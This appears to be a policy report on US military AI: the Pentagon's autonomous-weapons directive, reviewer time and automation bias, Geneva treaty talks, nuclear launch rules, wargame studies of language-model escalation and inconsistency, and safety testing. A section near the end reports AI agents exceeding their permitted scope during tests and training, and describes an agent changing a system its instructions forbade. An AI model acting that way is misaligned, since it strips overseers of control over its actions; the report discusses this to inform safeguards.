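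Some of the directive's other requirements are more definite. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. So a drone sent to hunt tanks in one valley must not follow them over the ridge into a town. Operators need training, controls they can easily understand and a clear way to switch functions off. But the directive does not require anyone to approve each target. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

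The Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons rather than banning them. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check, among other things, that people can exercise judgment over the weapon's use, that its design takes account of risks to anyone who is not a target, and that lawyers have examined it. A large enough change in the algorithms or the intended targets requires a new review, so a weapon built on a model that its developer replaces every few months could need frequent reviews.

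Many systems are exempt from this senior review. The table applies the rules to some typical cases.

| Case | How the directive treats it | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| An officer selects one column of tanks, and missiles home in on it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Software proposes the column, and an officer approves it | Semi-autonomous, or not a weapon system at all | No |
| Drones attack any tank of one model in a valley | Autonomous | Yes |
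| A warship's gun fires automatically at incoming missiles while the crew can stop it | Autonomous, with an exemption for defence | No |
| A supervised gun defends an uncrewed boat against enemy drones | Autonomous, with an exemption for defence | No |
| An AI agent attacks an enemy computer network | Outside the directive | No |

The exemption for defence makes sense because a crew under attack by 30 missiles cannot approve each shot. It covers only "materiel" targets (equipment), so a gun that fires automatically at people approaching a base would need review.

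The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials asks. This waiver does not cover the testing and legal review that other parts of the directive require. But Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could waive the testing, because the directive is not a statute.

It is unclear how often anyone has used the review. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, and after the 2023 revision the outlet still could not establish whether any had. Perhaps no project met the conditions, or officials granted waivers. Congress has since addressed waivers in Section 1061 of the defence act for 2026, which is titled "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09", according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*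 in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

The directive also applies only to the Defense Department. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic notes that it does not cover the CIA, which has been actively involved in American drone strikes abroad.

### Why targeting software falls outside it

The directive largely does not cover decision-support systems such as Maven, because the Pentagon excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Even within a weapon, software may find targets, show them to the operator and rank them by priority, provided the operator keeps control over which ones to attack. An officer who approves a list of 50 targets with one click has formally selected all 50. The officer must still follow the law of war, but the directive does not require any senior official to examine the software that produced the list.

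The directive requires AI inside a weapon to pass realistic tests of its robustness, but it barely covers software that only advises. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is therefore too sweeping when it reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific ways of testing it.

### Revisions in 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no new text appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon has changed the definitions or the review in the directive.

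The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence act for 2027 would write the review into law, so the Pentagon could not drop it by revising its own policy. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the draft would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, that the system record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and that the Pentagon keep a register of failures and near misses. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

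The rules on review will soon apply to more weapons. Hegseth wants the new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the services' scattered drone programmes, and its planners aim for a first working capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The planners say its task is to "rapidly build and sustain" large numbers of unmanned systems. Unless the Pentagon adds reviewers, the same few officials will have many more designs to examine, and waivers and exemptions will become more tempting.

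### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often describe human control by a person's position relative to the "loop", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. With a human **in the loop**, the system waits for a person to approve each attack. With a human **on the loop**, it attacks unless a person watching stops it. With a human **out of the loop**, nobody supervises the system's attacks after a person activates it.

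The directive does not use these phrases. It classes a weapon as autonomous whether the human is on the loop or out of it, because in both cases the weapon selects the target. The human's position can also change during a mission. If an enemy jams the radio link to a supervised drone, its operator is out of the loop until the link returns, unless the drone stops attacking.

Trump's memorandum is compatible with a human on the loop. It requires AI for national security to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to watch how a system works and what results it produces, and to "take corrective action as needed". A person can meet that standard without approving anything beforehand. But monitoring protects civilians only if the supervisor has time to notice a mistake and intervene before a missile hits the wrong building.

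### How long can a person look at each target?

Reviewers who must approve each strike need time as well as authority, so requiring approval may be less safe than it looks. If software proposes 1,000 targets a day and 20 reviewers each work eight hours, they have 9,600 minutes in total, or 9.6 minutes per target. The table varies these assumptions. The number of targets in its first row is roughly the daily average that American forces hit in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, but the number of reviewers is invented in every row.

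| Proposed targets | Reviewers | Minutes per target |
|---|---|---|
| 340 a day | 20 | 28.2 |
| 1,000 a day | 20 | 9.6 |
| 1,000 a day, each checked by two people | 20 | 4.8 |
| 3,000 a day | 20 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 a day | 60 | 28.8 |
| 500 within two hours | 7 on duty | 1.7 |

The last row probably shows the most realistic danger. If twenty people cover a whole day in three shifts, only about seven are on duty at any time, and targets do not arrive evenly. A staff that has enough time on average may have less than two minutes per target during an enemy attack, when mistakes are also most likely.

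These figures are upper limits, since they leave no time for meals, meetings or discussing doubtful cases. But planners can examine bridges and barracks months before a war, and these targets then need only a quick check on the day of an attack.

If a proper check takes 30 minutes, 20 reviewers can handle 320 targets a day, and 1,000 targets need 63 reviewers. A commander who wants to act on every target the software finds must either add reviewers or accept shorter checks. Such software is attractive because it saves staff, but part of that saving may come from less checking.

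In April 2024, +972 Magazine, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that staff spent about 20 seconds checking some of the people in Gaza whom a system called Lavender had marked as militants. The officers said staff often checked only that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously, so their account needs some caution, but 20 seconds is too short for any independent examination.

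### What the reviewer can see

More time helps only if the reviewer can check the evidence. In Maven, an officer might see a vehicle with a label, a position and a priority. The label may come from a drone video, an intercepted call and an informant's report, and the officer may not have the clearance or language skills to review all three. If a language model has summarised them, it may have left out that the informant was unsure. The officer would then be checking whether the summary sounds reasonable, but language models write reasonable-sounding text even when they are wrong.

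To check a system's output properly, a reviewer needs evidence from outside the system, however long they spend on the review. For example, to find out whether a building labelled as a barracks has become a clinic, they need a recent photograph or a map from another source.

Even a reviewer with good evidence will feel pressure to approve proposed targets. If 95 per cent of the proposals are right, a reviewer who approves everything is right 95 per cent of the time and never delays an operation. A reviewer who rejects a target has to justify the decision to a waiting commander, and if the target was real, it may fire on friendly troops an hour later. Wrongly approving a target often has no consequences for the reviewer, because the strike may never be investigated. But 50 of every 1,000 proposals would be wrong, and the reviewer's job is to find them.

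### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Horowitz, who had overseen the directive's revision, and Lauren Kahn tested it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers are similar, a short introductory course could make them trust a system more than they should. But the participants were members of the public with no training in the task and no responsibility for the result.

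In another 2024 experiment, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues asked volunteers to tell enemies from civilians in briefly shown images and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers usually reversed their decisions, and their final answers were much less accurate than their first ones. It was sensible to listen to a second opinion because the images were hard to remember, but the volunteers wrongly assumed that the robot had seen something they had missed.

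Training does not remove the problem. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. All of them diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model, but the researchers put errors into some of the advice given to half of them. That half scored about 73 per cent, against about 85 per cent for the others. The trial was small, and because the others had correct advice throughout, part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from believing bad advice. Still, doctors and targeting officers both have expert knowledge and little time, so the trial may be a better guide to military work than a survey of the public.

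None of the three experiments tested targeting officers on a real system. They show that people can easily accept bad advice, but not how often officers in a headquarters do so.

### People also make mistakes without AI

Defenders of military AI reply that unaided people are a poor standard to judge it against. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members under stress misread the data and reported that it was descending toward them.

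Software does not get tired or frightened, and it can make checks that people have no time for. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that it could compare each proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. Such a check might have helped in Minab, where the school that was hit stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base, but not if the planners already knew about the school. The April doctrine also suggests that AI could compare data from several sensors to verify information.

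This is a strong argument for using AI to question targets, but a weaker one for using it to propose more of them. A system that makes half as many mistakes per target but proposes four times as many targets makes twice as many mistakes in total. The doctrine itself warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight".

Armed forces could test how well their reviewers catch false targets. Airport security services insert artificial images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage and record whether the screener notices. A military could add false targets to the lists during exercises, such as a school bus labelled as a missile launcher, and count how many its officers approve. It could also have reviewers write down their own judgment before they see the software's output. Both measures would take up some of the time that the software is supposed to save.

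### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and some other weapons. The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, but governments disagree over whether these weapons need specific rules and whether those rules should be binding.

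About 100 countries want binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Before a treaty review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formally negotiating a binding agreement. Ukraine, which uses drones heavily against Russia, supported such an agreement or was at least willing to accept one, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua.

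The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Its main concern is that a person who activates a weapon without knowing what, when or where it will strike cannot judge whether the attack will harm too many civilians. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the UN human rights office also worries that armed groups and criminals could obtain such weapons.

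The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) notes that the United States has built its position around the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", which suggests a minimum that applies to every weapon. China proposed in 2022 to ban only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but part of its definition was that no one could stop the weapon once it had been started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict them little.

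The conference ran from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. According to the Greek news site InfoCom, diplomats told the press that Russian objections to the procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal sessions. The members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an agreement and recommend its legal status. Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* quotes the conference president, Julien Thöni, as saying that states will decide at the end whether the text is binding, non-binding or a mixture.

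The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", though the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and reminded governments that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The result is progress, because the members had previously agreed only to discuss possible elements of an agreement. But the convention works by consensus, so any state opposed to binding rules can still block them in 2028.

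Supporters could instead write a treaty outside the convention, as other governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. No opponent could then veto stricter rules. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would leave out some of the countries most likely to build such weapons.

Neither route would help the reviewer with less than two minutes per target much. Both concern weapons that attack without approval, so they would not cover a system like Maven as long as somebody approves the strike.

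### Nuclear launch decisions

American policy has been strictest about nuclear weapons. In its Nuclear Posture Review of 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use them. The guidance that accompanied Biden's AI memorandum of October 2024 forbade agencies to use AI to remove the human from that process. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

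Trump's memorandum of June 2026 rescinded Biden's memorandum and the guidance. Its public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but it provides for a classified annex, which may contain a replacement. There is no public evidence that the United States has changed how it would order a nuclear launch. In the defence act for 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decision, but this declaration is not a prohibition.

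The Senate committee's draft for 2027 would go further and prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang notes that the draft omits a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

A law would be harder to undo than Biden's guidance, but the Senate's would cover less, because it deals only with the decision to launch, not the information behind it. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. A more trusting officer could have passed the warning on as genuine, leaving Soviet leaders minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Under the Senate's rule, that would still be a human decision, even if everything the leaders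 knew about the attack had come from a machine.

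## How reliable are language models in military tasks?

Most public research on language models in war puts them in charge of a country in a simulated crisis and records what they choose. Armed forces mainly use the models to search, summarise and rank, whereas these experiments test decision-making, which the Pentagon says it keeps for people. The experiments are still useful because they show how much a model's advice can change with the wording or language of a question, or with a deadline.

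### The first experiments

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues used five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, to run a wargame among eight invented countries. A single model played all eight in each game. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions, which the researchers scored from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. They ran each game ten times. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that every model escalated at first and that the timing followed no predictable pattern. The model that escalated the most was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback to give answers people approve of.

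The same year, Lamparth and colleagues presented a scenario of a crisis between the United States and China to both language models and national security experts. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' answers changed with details of the scenario. Developers have since replaced all the models in both studies, so the scores are out of date. The comparison with experts is still useful because the main studies of 2026 have no human players.

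### Kenneth Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Each of the 30 possible actions had a number, hidden from the models, ranging from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, began at 450.

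At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The table shows how often each model reached the higher levels.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. Payne's program sometimes replaced a nuclear action with a more severe one to imitate the confusion of a real crisis, and both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began this way. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions this rule and the headlines it led to. The table counts those two accidents, so its other figures may include accidents too.

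Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. Its median highest level was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. A tester who had seen only games without a deadline would have called the model cautious.

No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. The other side backed down after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

### Did the game cause the escalation?

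League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect that such results come from the goals a game sets. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes their wargame about a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The models avoided war, even after the analysts gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. But League and Dawson played each version just a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves instead of picking from a list, and the analysts admit they do not know which difference mattered.

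Payne's rules give some support to their suspicion. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made concessions would usually have lost ground, so the models may have avoided them mainly because they were playing to win.

Panda and Reddie (2026) offer another explanation in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than accepting a defeat or ending a war. They also argue that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how human leaders would behave. Payne partly agrees. He presents his study as research into machine reasoning, but he hopes such games can also help analysts study real crises once researchers know where models and people differ.

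Payne answers the objection that the Cold War setting primed the models. He replies that each model played both countries and that the three behaved very differently in the same setting. This is a good reply about the differences between models, but it does not explain what they had in common, such as never conceding, which could still come from the rules or the training texts. League and Dawson propose a fairly inexpensive test of this, in which one model would play a few hundred games of one scenario, varying only the goals and how players choose their moves.

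Elbaum and Panter object that researchers have tested models without the care a sensible user would take. They repeated part of Rivera's wargame with a small model, Mistral 7B, and ran each version ten times. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

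The experiment shows that users have a lot of influence over the advice of at least this one model. But Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the more peaceful countries still achieved their aims. If fewer than 50 extra words can make a model much less aggressive, other words can presumably make it more aggressive.

### Different answers to the same question

The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), measures how often a model contradicts itself. In this project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, the researchers wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and gave each version to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

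A model's five answers to a question all agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. This share was 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in at least one run and a non-nuclear option in another.

Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time and used a fairly high temperature, so a military could get steadier, though not necessarily better, answers by lowering the temperature. If a model is almost equally likely to recommend a warning or an attack, a low temperature makes it give the same recommendation nearly every time, and the officer can no longer tell that the two were almost equally likely.

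A model can also give different advice on the same case depending on the language of the question. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power whose opponent had no nuclear weapons, running each version 30 times. When victory was already certain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 40 per cent of the runs in English, 17 per cent in Portuguese and none in French or Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason in English to the English prompt raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent.

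Three models took part in both studies, with very different results.

| Model | Recommended nuclear use (Jensen and colleagues) | Launched in English (Touchent's three scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Under 2% of answers | 100% in all three |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Under 2% | 83% to 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under 2% | 53% to 100% |

Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game, in which a launch guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate, partly because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. In the other study, the models advised countries such as Pakistan or France in more realistic crises. A launch rate therefore describes how a model behaved in one test and is not a reliable forecast of what it would recommend in a military headquarters.

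### Confident error

The models in Payne's study had to predict their opponent's next move, and they did this fairly well in games without a deadline. Claude's forecasts, for example, were off by an average of 85 points on the scale that ends at 1,000. The errors were larger when a model underestimated its opponent's aggression, averaging 135 points for GPT-5.2, 172 for Claude and 179 for Gemini.

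On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would mobilise its conventional forces and avoid nuclear weapons out of fear of Gemini's "95% nuclear superiority". GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign. Gemini's forecast gave a specific reason and a precise figure, as a good intelligence assessment would, so an officer would have had little cause to doubt it. A headquarters would also need to know how often a model is wrong when it reports high confidence, which the average error does not measure.

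Models sometimes make errors because they repeat what they have learned instead of examining the case. League and Dawson also ran wargames set in the time of Napoleon, and France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model assessing a modern adversary could make the same mistake by describing how that country fought its last war.

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested models on a task closer to an analyst's work, assessing the real war with Iran as it developed. After damage to the Natanz nuclear site in early March, the models sensibly rated nuclear threats as much more likely than a nuclear explosion. But some, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash, seemed to overestimate the chance that Iran would formally withdraw from its non-proliferation commitments. In a real briefing, that error could have made further strikes look more urgent than they were.

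### Agreement with the user

Models also tend to agree with what the user appears to think, a fault researchers call sycophancy. This matters in a headquarters because staff often ask for an assessment after their commander has formed a view.

Jensen and colleagues tested for a similar effect by adding two sentences to some escalation scenarios. One said that the country's survival was in danger, and the other raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7, a Chinese model. The other five models showed no significant change. The effect was moderate, and part of it may have been reasonable, because a threat to a country's survival is a reason to consider stronger measures.

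A suggestion is weaker than a general's stated opinion, though. A more direct test would give a model the same evidence twice, once with a note that the general believes a missile launcher is real and once with a note that he believes it is a decoy. Any difference between the assessments beyond the model's usual variation would come from the general's opinion.

### From invented crises to staff work

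Payne (2026) thinks the results of *Shall we play a game?* matter because models are beginning to support human strategists and will soon play a part in combat decisions at lower levels, although "no one's handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT." Jensen and colleagues are more cautious about their own test and write that multiple-choice questions do not approximate real use. A real adviser could suggest private talks, consult allies or ask for more information.

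The inconsistency in these experiments is probably the finding that applies best to other military tasks. In one scenario, Llama 4 Maverick recommended a conventional threat four times and conventional force once. An officer who asked only once could have received the recommendation to use force, with no sign that the model usually recommends a threat. If a language model ranks 50 targets, the same kind of variation could move a building from thirtieth place to third, where a hurried reviewer is much more likely to approve it. This is an inference, because none of the experiments tested target ranking.

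Escalation rates are harder to apply to staff work, such as summarising reports. A model doing this work is not competing for territory, and it typically fails by leaving out something important, which a test that asks it to choose from five options cannot detect.

Wargames are the exception, because in them a model may play the part of a country. In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a wargame with defence attachés from NATO countries. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), the institute's report on the game, examines whether AI can act as a realistic opponent. If an AI opponent behaved like Payne's models, officers would practise against an enemy that never makes concessions, and they might wrongly learn that there is no point in offering a real enemy a way out.

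### Old results and new models

Developers have already released successors to most of the models in the 2026 studies. A careful experiment takes months to run and publish, while Hegseth's rule allows 30 days for delivering a new model. Public research will therefore usually describe a model that the military has replaced or is about to replace. The military may also use a version trained differently from the public model, such as Claude Gov.

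Some results depend heavily on the model version. Claude Sonnet 4 never started an all-out nuclear war in the one game it was tested in, and GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline. Later versions of either model may behave differently and would need to be tested separately.

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found inconsistency in all five models it tested, including GPT-4, when they answered in their own words. Two years later, Jensen and colleagues used a different method and found it in eight newer models, so it is reasonable to expect it in current models until tests show otherwise. Studies since 2024 have also repeatedly found that wording affects models' answers, although the size of the effect varies greatly between models.

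### Agents that exceeded their permitted scope

In the crisis experiments, a model can only give bad advice or make a bad move in a game, whereas an AI agent can act on real computer systems. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond what they were permitted to do during tests and training, as in the July attack on Hugging Face.

These incidents are better evidence about the newest models than the crisis experiments, and they happened on real networks. But a few incidents do not show how often agents behave this way. In addition, some of the tests were meant to measure hacking skills, so the agents had more reason to look for a way into other systems than an agent sorting supply requests would have.

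The main lesson for a military is that telling an agent not to use a system does not prevent it from doing so. Suppose a military command asks an agent to find out why its supply reports arrive late. The agent's password also opens the fuel-ordering system, which its instructions tell it to leave alone. If changing a fuel order would make the reports arrive on time, the instruction is the only thing keeping the agent from changing it. A password that opens only the supply reports would be much safer, because the agent would have to break into the fuel system to change an order, and the network's defenders would have a chance to notice the attempt.

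Separating classified networks from the public internet protects outside companies more than it protects the military. An agent on a classified network is already close to secret data and to systems that units rely on during operations. The supplier may also be unable to see what the agent does there, so the military would have to detect any problem itself. An agent that makes hundreds of changes in a minute can do a lot of damage before anyone reads the log. A person therefore needs to approve any change that would be hard to reverse before the agent makes it.

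The danger an agent poses depends as much on its access as on its model. An assistant that can only read one folder and write a summary can do little outside its scope. Army Cyber Command's agents need much wider access, and some need tools for breaking into computers, so giving them more freedom, as the command plans to do, is riskier.

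## How does a military show that a system is safe enough to use?

Safety assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Suppose an army wants software that marks military vehicles in drone video. It first states the use, such as showing an analyst which parts of the video deserve a closer look, and the conditions, for instance daylight, open desert and one type of camera. It then sets a limit on failures, such as missing at most one vehicle in 20. Testers run the software on video that its developers have never seen. Someone who did not build the software and is not waiting to use it then judges whether the evidence shows that it is safe enough for that use in those conditions.

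The approval covers only the use and conditions that the army tested. Test results from a desert are a poor guide to how the system will perform in a snowy forest. If officers start attacking whatever the software marks, without an analyst checking it first, the army has changed the use, and the software needs a much lower failure rate even though nobody has altered it.

Engineers often present the argument that a system is safe as an assurance case, which links each claim about the system to the evidence for it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a proposal for the Pentagon, lists the origin of training data and cybersecurity test reports among the evidence. Under the proposal, the military would keep the case up to date for as long as it used the system.

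### Why general-purpose models are hard to assure

Staff may use a chatbot such as ChatGPT for many tasks, from writing award citations to comparing intelligence reports, so testers cannot list every request in advance. Users can also phrase a question in any way and in several languages, and experiments have shown that both wording and language can change a model's answer.

Failure is also hard to define. If a model summarises an informant's report and leaves out that he was unsure, a targeting officer would call that a serious error, but someone compiling a list of the day's reports might not mind. Scores on public tests may also be misleading, because the questions may have been in the model's training data, and a good score would then partly measure memorisation.

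An independent assessor needs to know how the supplier built the model, but suppliers usually treat this as a trade secret. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a report on workshops about certifying AI, calls this conflict fundamental. It also finds that auditors lack objective criteria for accepting an assurance case, so two auditors could disagree about the same case. Qualified assessors may also be hard to find. According to the technology trade association techUK, Britain has a limited supply of AI assurance services for defence and limited demand for them.

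Showing that a model is safe enough becomes manageable if the military approves it for only one narrow job, such as summarising maintenance reports in English with a link to each original. But the military then loses much of the flexibility that made the model attractive.

### Why most of a good detector's alarms can be false

Accuracy figures are easy to misread when a system looks for something rare. Suppose a detector examines 100,000 objects, of which 1,000 (1 per cent) are military vehicles. It correctly flags 950 of the vehicles (95 per cent) and wrongly flags 1,980 of the other 99,000 objects (2 per cent). An analyst therefore sees 2,930 alarms, of which only about 32 per cent are correct.

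The supplier could still truthfully advertise an accuracy of 98 per cent, because the detector classifies 97,970 of the 100,000 objects correctly. The table shows how the same detector would perform in other places.

| Military vehicles among 100,000 objects | Vehicles found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (a large city) | 95 | 1,998 | 5% |
| 1,000 (the example above) | 950 | 1,980 | 32% |
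| 20,000 (around a tank depot) | 19,000 | 1,600 | 92% |

A developer who tested the tank detector only on pictures of tank depots would expect 90% of its alarms to be right, but an officer using it over a city would find that 95% were wrong. This difference between test and field conditions may partly explain why more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in its first years.

In the example, reducing false alarms would raise the share of correct alarms much more than finding more of the vehicles would. If the detector found 99 per cent of the vehicles instead of 95, the share would rise only from 32 to 33 per cent. If it wrongly marked 0.2 per cent of the other objects instead of 2 per cent, the share would rise from 32 to 83 per cent.

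Whether 32 per cent is good enough depends on the use. The detector is valuable to an analyst who checks every alarm against other sources, because it cuts the number of objects to examine from 100,000 to 2,930. It would be disastrous if an officer used it to approve strikes after a glance. Neither would learn from the alarms about the 50 vehicles the detector missed.

### How many tests are enough?

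Suppose a system must fail less than once in 10,000 uses. If its true failure rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, its chance of passing *n* tests in a row would be 0.9999 to the power *n*, which falls to 5 per cent after about 30,000 tests. So if testers run 30,000 tests and see no failures, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000. As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free tests needed for this level of confidence is three divided by the maximum acceptable failure rate.

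| Tolerable failure rate | Tests needed without a failure | Time at 1,000 tests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Less than a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 300 days |

A test plan that allows for one failure needs about 47,000 tests to show the same failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Thirty thousand small variations on one question would reveal much less than 30,000 different questions.

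A computer can ask a language model 30,000 yes-or-no questions overnight and mark the answers. Summaries usually need a human marker. At five minutes each, marking 30,000 summaries would take 2,500 hours, or about ten people working eight hours a day, weekends included, for 30 days.

Hegseth's January strategy sets a deadline for delivering a model to military users after its public release, and testing has to fit within it. When a supplier replaces a model, testers can reuse their questions but not the old results, because the new model may fail where the old one did not. If a supplier released four models a year, testers would have to repeat the work four times for every use that requires a very low failure rate.

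For low-risk work, the Pentagon can meet the deadline and still test properly. A few hundred tests would be enough for a tool that drafts award citations, since a person reads each draft and a mistake does little harm. For riskier uses, the Pentagon could ask suppliers for access to new models before their public release, so that testing could start weeks earlier. It could also give the new model to office staff within 30 days and keep the previous one in Maven until testers had finished.

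### Who tests for the Pentagon?

Several groups test American military systems. The developer checks that a product works as designed. An authorising official decides whether it is secure enough to run on a military network. Each service has its own testers, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, who try equipment with soldiers in exercises. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees this operational testing across the Pentagon and independently assesses the results. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, published by POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, explains that operational tests are meant to show whether a weapon is useful in combat as well as whether it meets its specifications.

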